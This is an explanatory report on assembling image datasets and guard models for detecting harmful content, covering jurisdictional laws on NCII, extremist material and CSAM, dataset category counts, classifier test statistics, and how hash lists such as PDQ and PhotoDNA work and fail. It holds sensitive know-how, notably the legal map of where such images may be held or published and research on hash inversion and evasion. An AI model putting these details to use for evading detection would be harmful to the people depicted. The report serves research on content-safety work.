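Almost two-thirds of the papers created a new dataset, and a fifth of those didn't name a source. Others took images from sites such as Reddit and 4chan, where people often post non-consensual intimate images (NCII). One used pictures described as coming from hidden cameras. Researchers could have obtained consent without discussing it in their paper, but this is unlikely for images they collected from the web in bulk.

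The problem also affects general datasets. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, examined ImageNet and found pornographic pictures, including some taken up women's skirts. A team that uses a well-known dataset for harmless pictures may therefore already hold NCII.

Cintaqia and colleagues propose a data trust, in which people would knowingly contribute nude images for research and help govern their use. This could provide lawful images for a nudity classifier. It would help less with detecting non-consensual intimate images, because viewers often can't tell from a picture that the person didn't consent. Separate guidelines by McDonald, Qin and colleagues advise researchers not to redistribute nude datasets, and to use an existing nudity classifier where one is enough.

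Some recent work is more careful. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made nude images on 4chan, kept all its data within the research team. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of similar images on X, obtained ethics approval, analysed the data on the researchers' own servers and shared none of it. These precautions protect the people shown, but they also prevent other researchers from using the images to test classifiers.

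### What hosts and universities refuse

Hosts and universities often restrict images that the law allows. Hugging Face, which hosts many public AI datasets, bans sexual content created without explicit consent. GitHub, a site for sharing code, restricts gratuitously violent content. These companies can remove a dataset under their own rules without showing that it is illegal, so they can refuse to host extremist propaganda that a researcher in California has the right to publish.

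Platforms can also block collection. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* reports that X refused a late-2025 request for data under an EU law that lets researchers request public posts. The team collected the posts anyway and acknowledges that this probably broke X's rules. Breaking a platform's terms is normally a contract matter, not a crime. X's refusal may have been unlawful, since the European Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

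British universities are cautious about terrorist material because a mistake could lead to an arrest. Universities UK's *Oversight of security-sensitive research material in UK universities* recommends training ethics and IT officers on ethics review and secure storage. The University of Cambridge's *Guidelines for the storage and handling of security-sensitive research material* warns that distributing material that encourages terrorism could lead to prosecution, even if the material is already public. The University of Edinburgh's *Counter terrorism and security* very strongly advises researchers to get ethics approval first.

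A record of ethics approval would help a researcher prove that the work was academic research. But approval doesn't make an illegal act legal, and working without it isn't in itself a crime.

### Example: one team in three places

Suppose three university researchers, in London, Berlin and California, each want 500 images of extremist propaganda and 500 NCII images. The propaganda praises attacks but contains no practical instructions. The NCII images are real, non-extreme pictures of adults who never agreed to their publication. The table shows what each could probably do.

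| Researcher and images | Hold | Label | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, propaganda | Yes | Yes, with controlled access | High risk |
| London, NCII | Yes, with a data protection ground | Alone, or with a reasonable excuse | No |
| Berlin, propaganda | Yes | Yes | Possibly for research, but not if it glorifies cruel violence |
| Berlin, NCII | Risky if someone took the picture secretly | Risky, especially with annotators | No |
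| California, propaganda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California, NCII | Yes | Probably, with controlled access | Only under the scientific exception, and with a risk of lawsuits |

The team would also have to exclude any intimate picture that might show someone under 18, because CSAM law would then apply in all three places. It is often impossible to confirm the age of a person in a picture from an anonymous forum, so the team might have to discard much of what it found.

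Working together adds risks. Under English law, the London researcher would be sharing non-consensual intimate images by sending them to Berlin. If the Californian plans to publish the propaganda, the London researcher could commit an offence by helping to prepare it, because possessing it with a view to distribution can be an offence. Data protection law also applies to identifiable people in the propaganda, such as hostages and victims, and the Berlin researcher would normally need their consent to publish the pictures.

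The team could probably publish most of the propaganda if the Californian collected and released it independently. The team couldn't safely publish any of the NCII. Asking 500 people for permission would be difficult, because many would be impossible to identify and contacting the others could cause them more distress.

### Comparison of the rules

The table covers legal limits only, not the rules of hosts and universities.

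| Image type | Place | Possession | Sharing | Research exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist instructions | UK | Offence | Offence if intentional or reckless | Academic research, for possession only |
| Terrorist propaganda | UK | Lawful unless for illegal distribution | Offence if intentional or reckless | None, but a non-endorsement defence |
| Terrorist content online | EU regulation | Not covered | Hosts must remove public content when ordered | Yes |
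| Christchurch attack video | New Zealand | Offence | Offence | Only with an exemption in advance |
| NCII | US federal law | Lawful for adult images | Publishing online is an offence | Yes, if reasonable and in good faith |
| NCII | England and Wales | No general offence for adult images | Offence, even with one person | Not named, but reasonable excuse may apply |
| Extreme pornography | England and Wales | Offence | Often an offence under obscenity law | Not named, but a legitimate reason may apply to possession |
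| Animal crush videos | US federal law | Lawful | Offence | None for studying the videos |
| Nazi symbols | Germany | Lawful unless for illegal distribution | Offence to distribute or use publicly | Yes |
| Identifiable self-harm, medical and victim photographs | EU and UK | Needs a data protection ground | Needs a ground, and often consent to publish | Yes, with safeguards |

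## Which harm categories have too few images

Criminal law does not appear to be the main reason that safety datasets lack certain images. It may explain why none of the datasets compared below has a category for CSAM. But some lawful subjects, such as drugs and defamation, are also scarce, while sexual images are fairly common despite strict rules on consent.

### Published counts

Dataset makers count different things. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, counted individual images. They used 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones. Three of the authors labelled the 12,932 results and judged 1,832 of the real images unsafe.

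Helff and colleagues built the LlavaGuard dataset on an existing collection of photographs for research on moral judgement. Most of the photographs showed violence or hate. Almost none were sexual, and only a few showed self-harm or animal cruelty, so the team added images from Google and Bing until every category had at least 100 images.

Two other datasets use individually harmless pictures. RMS, from *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025), has 35,610 pairs of a photograph and a text that are risky only together, such as a picture of a bookstore and a message about heating. MIIT, from *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026), has 1,434 sets of mostly AI-generated pictures whose harmful meaning appears only in the whole set.

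Wang and colleagues publish the most detailed counts, which cover SafeAtlas-VL. In the narrowest categories, they count requests about images rather than the images themselves, and several requests can share one image. A dash in the table means the dataset has no separate category for that harm.

| Harm | UnsafeBench (real unsafe images) | LlavaGuard (images) | MIIT (sets of images) | RMS (image-text pairs) | SafeAtlas-VL (requests) |
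|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 174 | 100+ | 239 | 990 | 5,610 |
| Gore or shocking content | 137 | – | 179 | – | 29,341 |
| Hate or discrimination | 116 | 100+ | 270 | 4,763 | 54,898 |
| Sexual content | 352 | 100+ | 120 | 861 | – |
| Self-harm | 72 | 100+ | 207 | 5,632 | – |
| Drugs | – | – | – | – | 3,862 |
| Animal cruelty | – | 100+ | – | – | 7,559 |
| Invasion of privacy | – | – | – | 107 | 11,875 |
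| Defamation | – | – | – | – | 1,801 |
| CSAM | – | – | – | – | – |

Some harms also appear inside broader categories. For example, UnsafeBench includes drugs under illegal activity (185 real images), and MIIT includes them under regulated goods (289 sets).

A category with many examples can still have too few harmful images. RMS has 5,632 examples for self-harm but excludes any picture that was harmful by itself, so a model trained on them would see no wounds. UnsafeBench has only 72 real images in this category, but its annotators judged each one unsafe without any accompanying text.

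A dataset may contain images of a harm even if it has no category for that harm. SafeAtlas-VL has no category for sexual content, but it collected images by matching them to written descriptions, and one description for sexism was "An image of explicit nudity". A nude picture could therefore be classified as unfair treatment.

Published counts can also exceed the number of images other researchers can get. Wang and colleagues have so far made 594,487 of their 746,895 training images available on their download page, and the rest are due in a later release.

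### Image categories in guard models

A guard model that accepts images may not check them for every harm in its policy. OpenAI's free moderation service scores each input from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, but its November 2026 documentation lists seven of them as text only. The table compares the service with LlavaGuard and with SafeAtlas Guard, the models that Wang and colleagues trained on their dataset.

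| Harm | OpenAI moderation | LlavaGuard | SafeAtlas Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Text and images | Images | Text and images |
| Self-harm | Text and images | Images | No separate category |
| Sexual content | Text and images | Images | No separate category |
| Hate | Text only | Images | Text and images |
| Harassment | Text only | Images | Text and images |
| Illicit acts | Text only | Images | Text and images |
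| Sexual content about minors | Text only | No separate category | No separate category |

If a developer submits an image without text, OpenAI's service returns a score of 0 for every text-only category. The developer could mistake that zero for a finding that a racist meme is harmless, although the response includes a field that lists which types of input each score covers.

The image categories haven't changed in two years. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced the same ones and said the company was working to add more.

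Criminal law could explain why the service doesn't check images for sexual content about minors, and OpenAI offers approved organisations a separate classifier for that. But it can't easily explain why the service doesn't check images for hate, because US law protects most hateful images and researchers have been able to use Facebook's dataset of 10,000 memes since 2020.

False alarms may be a better explanation. When Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, on UnsafeBench, it caught about 86% of the hateful images but flagged 42.5% of the harmless images in the same category. A platform that removed every image the model flagged would delete many harmless ones.

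In a test by Lv and colleagues, who joined each set of MIIT pictures into a single image, OpenAI's service caught only 16% of the harmful ones. The service doesn't check images for hate or illicit acts, which may have lowered its score, since hate, regulated goods and financial crime make up 48% of MIIT's harmful sets. However, three other commercial services caught only 10 to 30%, so the missing categories probably aren't the whole explanation.

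Guard models often perform worse when they have only an image to judge, even if they cover the harm in images. Wang and colleagues tested 13 multimodal guard models on HarmImageTest, which contains images without requests, and none had an F1 score above 70%. On VLGuard, where the models judge an image together with a request, seven scored above 88%. The tests contain different images and may differ in difficulty, but a model can often recognise a harmful request from its wording alone.

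### What causes the gaps

Criminal law clearly explains the absence of CSAM. UnsafeBench's policy lists it as an example of illegal activity, but the team reports that the dataset contains no images that are illegal to view or own. MSTS left the subject out partly for legal reasons.

Drugs are a counter-example, because photographs of them are generally legal to hold. Only 0.7% of SafeAtlas-VL's 528,916 requests concern drugs, compared with 3.5% for gambling. The category called "Illegal Drugs" covers only false claims about drugs and has 297 requests, while another 3,565 fall under drug crime.

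RMS has no category for drugs or gambling. Qu and colleagues required every photograph and text in the dataset to be harmless on its own, and they reasoned that these two risks would need a harmful picture or text. The dataset's design causes this gap, which would exist even if every image were free to use.

A dataset's design also affects how many examples of privacy harm it has. Privacy is the smallest category in RMS, with 107 pairs, but SafeAtlas-VL has 13,481 images labelled for it. The RMS team started with 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes and had an AI model suggest what could go wrong in each. For SafeAtlas-VL, Wang and colleagues searched a far larger pool for specific scenes, such as exposed personal data. Both teams were collecting lawful material, so the law can't explain the difference.

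Defamation accounts for 259 of the 228,727 images that SafeAtlas-VL labels individually, or about 0.1%. Such images are scarce because the harm comes from a false statement about someone, which a picture alone seldom conveys. A portrait normally becomes defamatory only when somebody adds a false caption or presents it misleadingly.

The shortage of unsafe self-harm images in UnsafeBench is harder to explain. Among its real images, the self-harm category has 72 unsafe and 443 safe images, while the sexual content category has 352 unsafe and 158 safe. Licensing probably did not cause this difference, because the team searched the same index for both categories and describes no licence check. The search terms may have contributed. The policy's examples of self-harm included nail-biting and hair-pulling, and annotators could reasonably have judged many such pictures harmless.

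Licences matter more to teams that clear the rights before they publish. UnsafeBench, LlavaGuard and SafeAtlas-VL all contain images taken from the web, so their counts don't show how many examples a team could publish under open licences. MSTS is a better guide because all its photographs are free for commercial use, but its small size is also due to the time it takes to write and review every prompt by hand.

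Measures to protect annotators mainly remove severe examples, such as the very graphic pictures that NVIDIA's annotators skipped. The UnsafeBench team instead labelled every image themselves, to avoid exposing other people to harmful content. This kept severe images in the dataset but limited how many images it could include, because only three people did the labelling.

### An example of how images drop out

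The calculation below combines the limits by multiplying the number of candidate images by the share that is lawful to hold, the share of those with an open licence, and the share of the remainder that a team can publish while respecting the people shown. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, not estimates.

| Subject | Candidates | Lawful to hold | Openly licensed | Respectful to publish | Images left |
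|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knives | 1,000,000 | 100% | 5% | 90% | 45,000 |
| Self-harm wounds | 20,000 | 50% | 2% | 5% | 10 |
| CSAM | Any number | 0% | – | – | 0 |

Most images of kitchen knives lack an open licence, but there are so many candidates that enough remain. There are far fewer candidate images of self-harm wounds, and most are excluded at two separate steps, first for lacking an open licence and then because publishing them would be disrespectful. Of 20,000 candidates, 10,000 are lawful to hold, 200 of those have an open licence, and only 10 of those are also respectful to publish.

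Removing one limit can add many images. The team could publish 500 self-harm images if it negotiated a licence for every lawful one, or 100 if it instead got permission from half of the people in the openly licensed images. A developer training a private guard model could have many more if a copyright exception covered the copying.

None of these measures would produce a single CSAM image for an ordinary developer, because anything multiplied by zero is still zero.

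The steps may overlap in practice. A hospital that releases a wound photograph under an open licence may already have the patient's permission. The share of openly licensed pictures that are respectful to publish could therefore be much higher than 5%. If so, the source of the images would matter more than the number of candidates.

### What a small test set can show

Ten images may be enough to show that a model often fails, but not that it rarely fails. If a model's true failure rate is *p* and a tester chooses *n* images independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tester sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%.

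| Test images, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | No bound |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 72 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that has no failures on five test images could still fail on almost half of all similar images, and a tester who has no images learns nothing about the failure rate.

MSTS has five images for each of its 40 hazards, so a perfect result on one hazard is weak evidence of safety. The suite asks two questions about each image, or ten per hazard, but a model that misreads an image may answer both badly. Because the prompts aren't fully independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect result probably lies between 26% (for ten independent prompts) and 45% (for five). Röttger and colleagues warn against relying on the suite alone to certify a model as safe. It is better suited to finding problems, and its overall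 results are more precise because they use all 400 prompts.

These bounds also assume that the test images resemble the ones a model will process in use. UnsafeBench's 72 real self-harm images would give a bound of 4%, but they all came from one web index and a short list of search terms. A model could handle all of them correctly and still fail often on pictures from a private support group.

Having too few harmful images can also make a model look worse than it is. UnsafeBench has 160 hateful images, counting AI-generated ones, and 830 harmless images in the same category. GPT-4V's F1 score on these images was 0.42, mainly because its false alarms far outnumbered the hateful images it caught. If it made errors at the same rates on equal numbers of hateful and harmless images, its score would be 0.75.

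GPT-4V scored 0.85 on sexual content, where unsafe images outnumber safe ones 683 to 371. Comparing the published scores therefore exaggerates how much harder hate is to detect.

### Whether large models reduce the need for examples

A large vision-language model can follow a written policy, so a developer may be able to describe a harm instead of collecting thousands of training images. The developer still needs some test images to check whether the model applies the description correctly.

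Results from SafeAtlas-VL suggest that a category's difficulty doesn't depend mainly on its number of training examples. Counting images, requests and responses, the dataset has about 5,000 training examples for defamation and nearly 24,000 for false beliefs. Yet the largest SafeAtlas Guard model named the correct category for 85% of the defamation examples in the test set and only 53% of those about false beliefs. Many of the test examples include text, though, which may make defamation easy to spot, so the result doesn't show that a model could recognise it from a picture.

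Lv and colleagues tested three large general models on images from older datasets. Newer models have since replaced those three, so today's best models would probably score higher.

| Model | Accuracy on UnsafeBench | Accuracy on LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 83.8% |

About 60% of UnsafeBench's images are safe, so a program that labeled every image safe would be right about 60% of the time. The large models do better but still make many errors. Some of these errors may reflect disputed labels, because UnsafeBench's annotators agreed only moderately with one another. InternVL3.5-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 76.3%, the same as GPT-5.4. If more capable models don't score higher, unclear labels may be limiting all their scores.

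Averages can also hide a weak category. Lv and colleagues trained their own model, MiShield, on MIIT and found that it did better on regulated goods and violence than on sexual content and gore. They attribute this to clearer evidence in the stronger categories, since a weapon is usually easy to identify, while a red liquid could be blood, food or paint. But the weaker categories also had fewer examples (120 and 179 sets, compared with 289 and 239), so the experiment can't separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of ambiguity.

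Helff and colleagues tested more directly whether models follow a written policy. They took images labelled unsafe and changed the policy to allow the category in question, which made "safe" the correct answer. GPT-4o gave that answer for about 82% of these images, judging from its published scores, while ImageGuard, a dedicated guard model, did so for only about 17%.

That result is weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar harms, because a model can pass by calling everything safe. Llama Guard 3 Vision missed more than 99% of the unsafe images under the normal policy but did almost perfectly when the policy allowed them. A stronger test would ban something the model had never learned to flag, which would require images of it.

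If no lawful images exist, a developer could test the model with text descriptions instead. MSTS shows a risk of doing so, although its results come from 2024 models. Röttger and colleagues rewrote all 400 prompts to describe in text what the picture had shown.

| Model | Unsafe answers with images | Unsafe answers with text only | Safe by accident with images | Safe by accident with text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
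| MiniCPM-2.6 | 7.3% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

A text-only test would have missed about two-thirds of the unsafe answers from MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model. When shown a photograph of a person and asked about hanging "them", the model approved, but it refused when the question mentioned a person in words.

GPT-4o gave equally few unsafe answers with text and with images, so text may be a better substitute for images when a model understands pictures well. It still misunderstood more of the prompts with images, but those misunderstandings happened to be harmless. Ten prompts per hazard are also too few to show whether GPT-4o was equally safe with text and images on any particular hazard.

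## Hash lists: finding known illegal images without keeping them

Developers who are not allowed to hold CSAM can check a dataset for known examples using hash lists. An organisation with permission to hold the images computes a short code, called a hash, from each one and shares the codes. Developers then compute hashes for their own files and look for matches, without having to view illegal images. Hash lists help developers remove illegal images from datasets, but they don't provide images for training or testing a guard model.

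### Exact and perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, depends on every bit of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and two different files almost never share one by accident. But a copy stops matching once a website resizes or recompresses it, even if nobody can see the difference.

A perceptual hash depends on how a picture looks, so slightly altered copies have similar hashes, and the software searches for close matches as well as identical ones. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the standard perceptual hash for CSAM. Microsoft controls access to it, so McKeown and Buchanan (2023) left it out of their large comparison of hashing methods, *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*. They did test PDQ, which Meta launched in 2019 and whose code is public.

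### How PDQ works

The documentation for one version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, sets out these steps:

1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Convert the colours to shades of grey.
3. Blur the result and reduce it to a grid of 64 × 64 brightness values.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, and keep a 16 × 16 block of numbers for the broadest patterns.
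5. Find the median of those 256 numbers, then write 1 for each number above it and 0 for each of the others.

If A(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y, the transform in step 4 computes each number B(u, v) as follows, apart from a constant factor:

B(u, v) = Σ A(x, y) × cos[π(2x + 1)u / 128] × cos[π(2y + 1)v / 128]

The sum covers every position in the grid, so x and y run from 0 to 63, and u and v each run from 1 to 16. Low values of u and v describe gradual changes from light to dark across the picture. Values above 16 describe finer detail, and PDQ discards them. Compression mainly affects fine detail, so it changes few of the bits.

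To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ. For example, 10110010 and 10100011 differ in two places, so the distance between them is two. PDQ's recommended threshold is 31, so two pictures match if their 256-bit hashes differ in at most 31 places. A higher threshold would catch more altered copies but also flag more unrelated pictures.

### Who keeps the lists

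The largest lists cover CSAM. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says the centre was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies at the end of 2025. Its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) had 3,224,085 hashes at the same date, including 317,101 that it added that year, according to its *All-time hash data*. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's national tipline, gave LAION 14 million hashes in 2024.

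Two other hash lists cover different material. StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, is for adults who fear that someone will share their intimate pictures. They create the hash on their own device and send only the hash, so the picture stays with them. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry group, runs a shared list of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material for its member companies.

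| Operator | Material | Hashes | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | CSAM | More than 12.1 million | End of 2025 |
| IWF | CSAM | 3.2 million | End of 2025 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | CSAM | 14 million | March 2024 |
| StopNCII | Intimate images of adults | Current size unclear | – |
| GIFCT | Terrorist and violent extremist material | Current size unclear | – |

Adding these figures would not give the number of known illegal images, because several operators may list the same picture and one operator may list several versions of a picture.

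NCMEC runs Take It Down, a service similar to StopNCII, for sexual images taken before the person shown turned 18. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions about more than 273,000 images and videos. Platforms choose whether to use the resulting hashes. In the UK, codes of practice under the Online Safety Act require certain services to use hash matching for CSAM.

A developer needs both a hash list and matching software, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns that some services provide only one. Eligible companies can get PhotoDNA through the Tech Coalition, an industry group, and IWF offers a simpler matching service to small businesses. These routes mainly suit companies that run online services. A university team or a non-profit that builds datasets may have to partner with a list operator instead.

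### LAION-5B: checking billions of links

LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion web images, is a source for several safety datasets and supplied training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied the misuse of online services, examined the index for known CSAM. US law did not allow the team to look at the images, so other organisations had to do it.

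Thiel chose entries that seemed more likely to be illegal and sent their web addresses to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service. The service fetched each picture and compared it with known CSAM, so Stanford didn't have to download it. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection then viewed the matches and rejected any false ones. Thiel used the confirmed matches to choose more entries to check. The team also ran a classifier for new CSAM on some of the remaining images, and compared exact hashes in LAION's records with a list from NCMEC.

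The study found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The study itself calls its count "a significant undercount", partly because hash lists are incomplete and many pictures had gone offline. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked. Thiel's rough guess was that the true number could be two to five times as high.

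Thiel says the PhotoDNA service accepted about five requests a second by default. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion addresses would have taken about 37 years, so the team could not check them all.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It already had exact hashes of the original images, which it had computed in early 2023 after Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could replace images at expired addresses. LAION cleaned the dataset by comparing these hashes with the lists, so it didn't have to open any links.

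LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. It counted 1,129 matches with hashes from the Canadian Centre, 18 from the IWF and 1,714 from Stanford. These total 2,861, so some links apparently matched hashes from more than one source. LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information, although many turned out to contain nothing sensitive.

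Publishing a cleaned version created a new risk, because anyone with the old version could compare the two and see which links were missing. LAION therefore removed about 65 million other entries that its filters had flagged as suspicious, which hid the illegal links among many more others.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound on the number of links leading to CSAM. That is reasonable for exact copies of images its partners already knew about, because many of the links were probably dead. It isn't an upper bound on all the CSAM in the dataset, because exact hashes miss resized copies of known images and no list contains images that investigators haven't yet seen.

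LAION also estimates that about 1,228 of the links were dead, a figure it got by subtracting Stanford's 1,008 confirmed links from its own total. But Stanford had checked only part of the dataset, so some of those 1,228 links may still have worked.

Cleaning the published list could not remove pictures that other teams had already downloaded or change models already trained on the original dataset.

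### NudeNet: illegal images in a safety dataset

NudeNet is a closer example for makers of safety datasets, because researchers use it to build nudity detectors. It contains more than 700,000 images from sources such as social media and adult pornography sites. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that image matching and manual review had found nearly 680 known or suspected abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors in the dataset. More than 120 showed identified or known victims.

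The centre looked only for material it already knew about, so the dataset may contain more. But its count includes some harmful images that may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

The centre also found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used its images or used a classifier trained on them. Of the 50 it examined closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier. Most researchers in this sample therefore probably never held the illegal pictures, but those who downloaded the full dataset did, and some may still have copies.

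The Academic Torrents website had offered the dataset since June 2019. After the centre sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available on the site, but this could not delete existing copies. US researchers who learn of the finding and keep the full dataset risk a possession charge, and the dataset has far too many suspect images to qualify for the narrow defence described earlier.

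About one in 1,000 NudeNet images was on the centre's list of known or suspected material, while one in 2.6 million LAION-5B links matched a list. The two searches used different methods and definitions, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, a difference this large suggests that collecting sexual images in bulk carries a much higher risk than collecting general images, even when the purpose is to detect nudity.

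The centre says such contamination is "largely preventable". A hash check before NudeNet's release would have caught any images already on a list in 2019. Later checks would also have been necessary, since operators add images every year. The centre recommends that dataset distributors give users a way to report illegal images, and that university ethics boards ask where the data came from.

### How accurate perceptual hashes are

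McKeown and Buchanan measured PDQ's accuracy on about a million ordinary Flickr photographs. They made seven altered versions of each of 250,000 photographs and compared each version with its original. They also compared each photograph in the full collection with 50 random others. The table converts their average results into the number of differing bits, and 31 or fewer counts as a match.

| Pictures compared | Average number of differing bits |
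|---|---|
| Original and heavily compressed copy | 2 |
| Original and enlarged copy | 6 |
| Original and small thumbnail | 18 |
| Original and watermarked copy | 26 |
| Original and copy with one of three other simple edits | 83 to 127 |
| Two unrelated photographs | 128 |

PDQ is therefore reliable for the changes websites routinely make when they store a picture. It is less reliable for watermarked copies, because the average was close to the threshold and results varied widely. For the three other edits, the average was far outside the threshold, even though a person would still recognise the picture. A dataset that passes a PDQ check may still contain altered copies of known images.

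McKeown and Buchanan found that NeuralHash, which Apple designed to identify CSAM, was the most robust to the changes overall. They couldn't include PhotoDNA, the most common tool for detecting CSAM, so their experiment doesn't show how it would perform.

PDQ rarely confuses unrelated photographs. The distances between their hashes averaged around 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about eight, so the threshold is about 12 standard deviations below the average. One pair out of about 50 million differed by only 10 bits, but the two photographs may have been near-duplicates, because the team had removed only exact duplicates. In another 87.5 million comparisons between altered versions of different photographs, the closest pair differed by 52 bits, so there were no false matches.

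These results are good, but they do not establish a false-match rate for a real list. A matching system compares every image with millions of hashes, and any of those comparisons can produce a false match. With NCMEC's 12.1 million hashes, limiting false matches to one per million images would require no more than about one error in 12 trillion comparisons. An experiment with fewer than 140 million comparisons can't confirm such a low rate.

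Besides chance, false matches could come from pictures with little detail or the same layout, such as blank pages and screenshots, whose hashes may be similar even though they aren't copies. A test on ordinary photographs may therefore understate the number of false matches in a web scrape, which contains many other kinds of images. PDQ includes a quality score that helps users identify pictures with too little detail.

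### False matches in very large datasets

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when nearly every image is harmless. A perceptual hash system that wrongly flags one image in a million would make 5,850 false matches across 5.85 billion images, more than twice the number of links that LAION removed. The table compares this with NudeNet at the same error rate, assuming that the system finds every listed image and that all of the listed images are illegal.

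| Dataset | Images | Expected false matches | Listed images | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 700,000 | 0.7 | 680 | 99.9% |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 5,850 | 2,236 | 28% |

The system is equally accurate in both cases, but its flags are less likely to be correct for LAION-5B because known illegal images make up a much smaller share of that dataset. LAION avoided this problem by using exact hashes, but these cannot find altered copies.

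Amazon had a much worse result in practice when it scanned billions of publicly available items in 2025 before using them to train AI models. It flagged 1,098,047 of them as possible CSAM, removed them from the training data and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376, or 0.4%, and the company retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

Amazon doesn't give the exact number of items it scanned. If it scanned between two and ten billion, its false-match rate was between about one in 1,800 and one in 9,100, which is more than 100 times the rate assumed in the table. The high rate was partly deliberate. A company spokesperson said Amazon used "an over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing illegal images, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). In a letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) said it had since added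 filters that substantially reduced false matches.

The harm from a false match depends on what the company does next. Deleting 5,850 harmless pictures from LAION-5B would remove only one millionth of the dataset, so a cautious developer can use a loose matching threshold when cleaning data. But if the company reports its matches, someone has to deal with each report. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, and more than 1.1 million of them were Amazon's reports about training data, which contained no actionable information about offenders or victims.

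A false match on a user's account can be even more serious, since it could lead to a police report about an innocent person. Amazon has people verify hash matches for its photo storage service, which reported 21,437 images in 2025, few enough to check individually. The drawback is that reviewers have to look at the images that turn out to be illegal.

### Whether a hash reveals the picture

A perceptual hash necessarily gives some information about what a picture looks like, because it records the broad pattern of light and dark, while a cryptographic hash gives no useful information about this. The difference matters to people who don't want anyone to see an intimate picture and so send StopNCII its hash instead.

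Microsoft originally said that nobody could reconstruct a picture from its PhotoDNA hash. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) notes that a later blog post disputed this. It also cites two studies in which classifiers inferred information about a picture, such as the type of object it showed, from its NeuralHash code alone. A NeuralHash code has 96 bits, compared with 1,152 for PhotoDNA, so even a short hash can reveal some content.

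*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) tested whether software could rebuild pictures from their hashes. The best reconstructions from PhotoDNA scored 100% for similarity to the original, and the best from PDQ and NeuralHash scored 96.88%. PhotoDNA also revealed more on average than the other two.

These scores came from another perceptual hash, aHash, which compares coarse blocks of light and dark, so a reconstruction could score 100% and still be too blurred to identify the person. But the result still shows that operators should protect perceptual hashes of intimate pictures as sensitive data.

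Leakage also affects whether operators can share their lists more widely. LAION suggests mixing hashes of illegal images with many irrelevant ones, so that dataset makers could use the combined list freely. The risk of leakage is lower with exact hashes, like those LAION used, than with perceptual ones. However, an open list of either kind could help offenders learn which of their files platforms can recognise, so operators have good reason to keep vetting users.

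Reconstructing images from hashes also raises a legal question, because US law treats stored data as CSAM if someone can convert it into an illegal image, as 404 Media explains. A blurred guess based on 256 bits is unlikely to meet that definition, but much clearer reconstructions would weaken the argument for treating hashes as harmless codes.

### What hash lists cannot replace

Hashes work best against pictures that people keep sharing. NCMEC describes one child whose abuse images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to it. Once an analyst has added the hash of such a picture to a list, platforms can block later uploads of close copies without anyone viewing it again.

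Hash lists don't help with a picture that no operator has seen. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025, 13.9 million were unique. The lists would need to cover all of them. Some were already on a list, so the figure doesn't measure how much material was new.

Generated images make this harder because a model can produce a different picture each time. An operator can list a generated image after finding it, and NCMEC offers companies a separate list of AI-generated CSAM. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had placed more than 158,000 images and videos in that category. Companies can use the list to block re-uploads of those files, but not to detect newly generated images.

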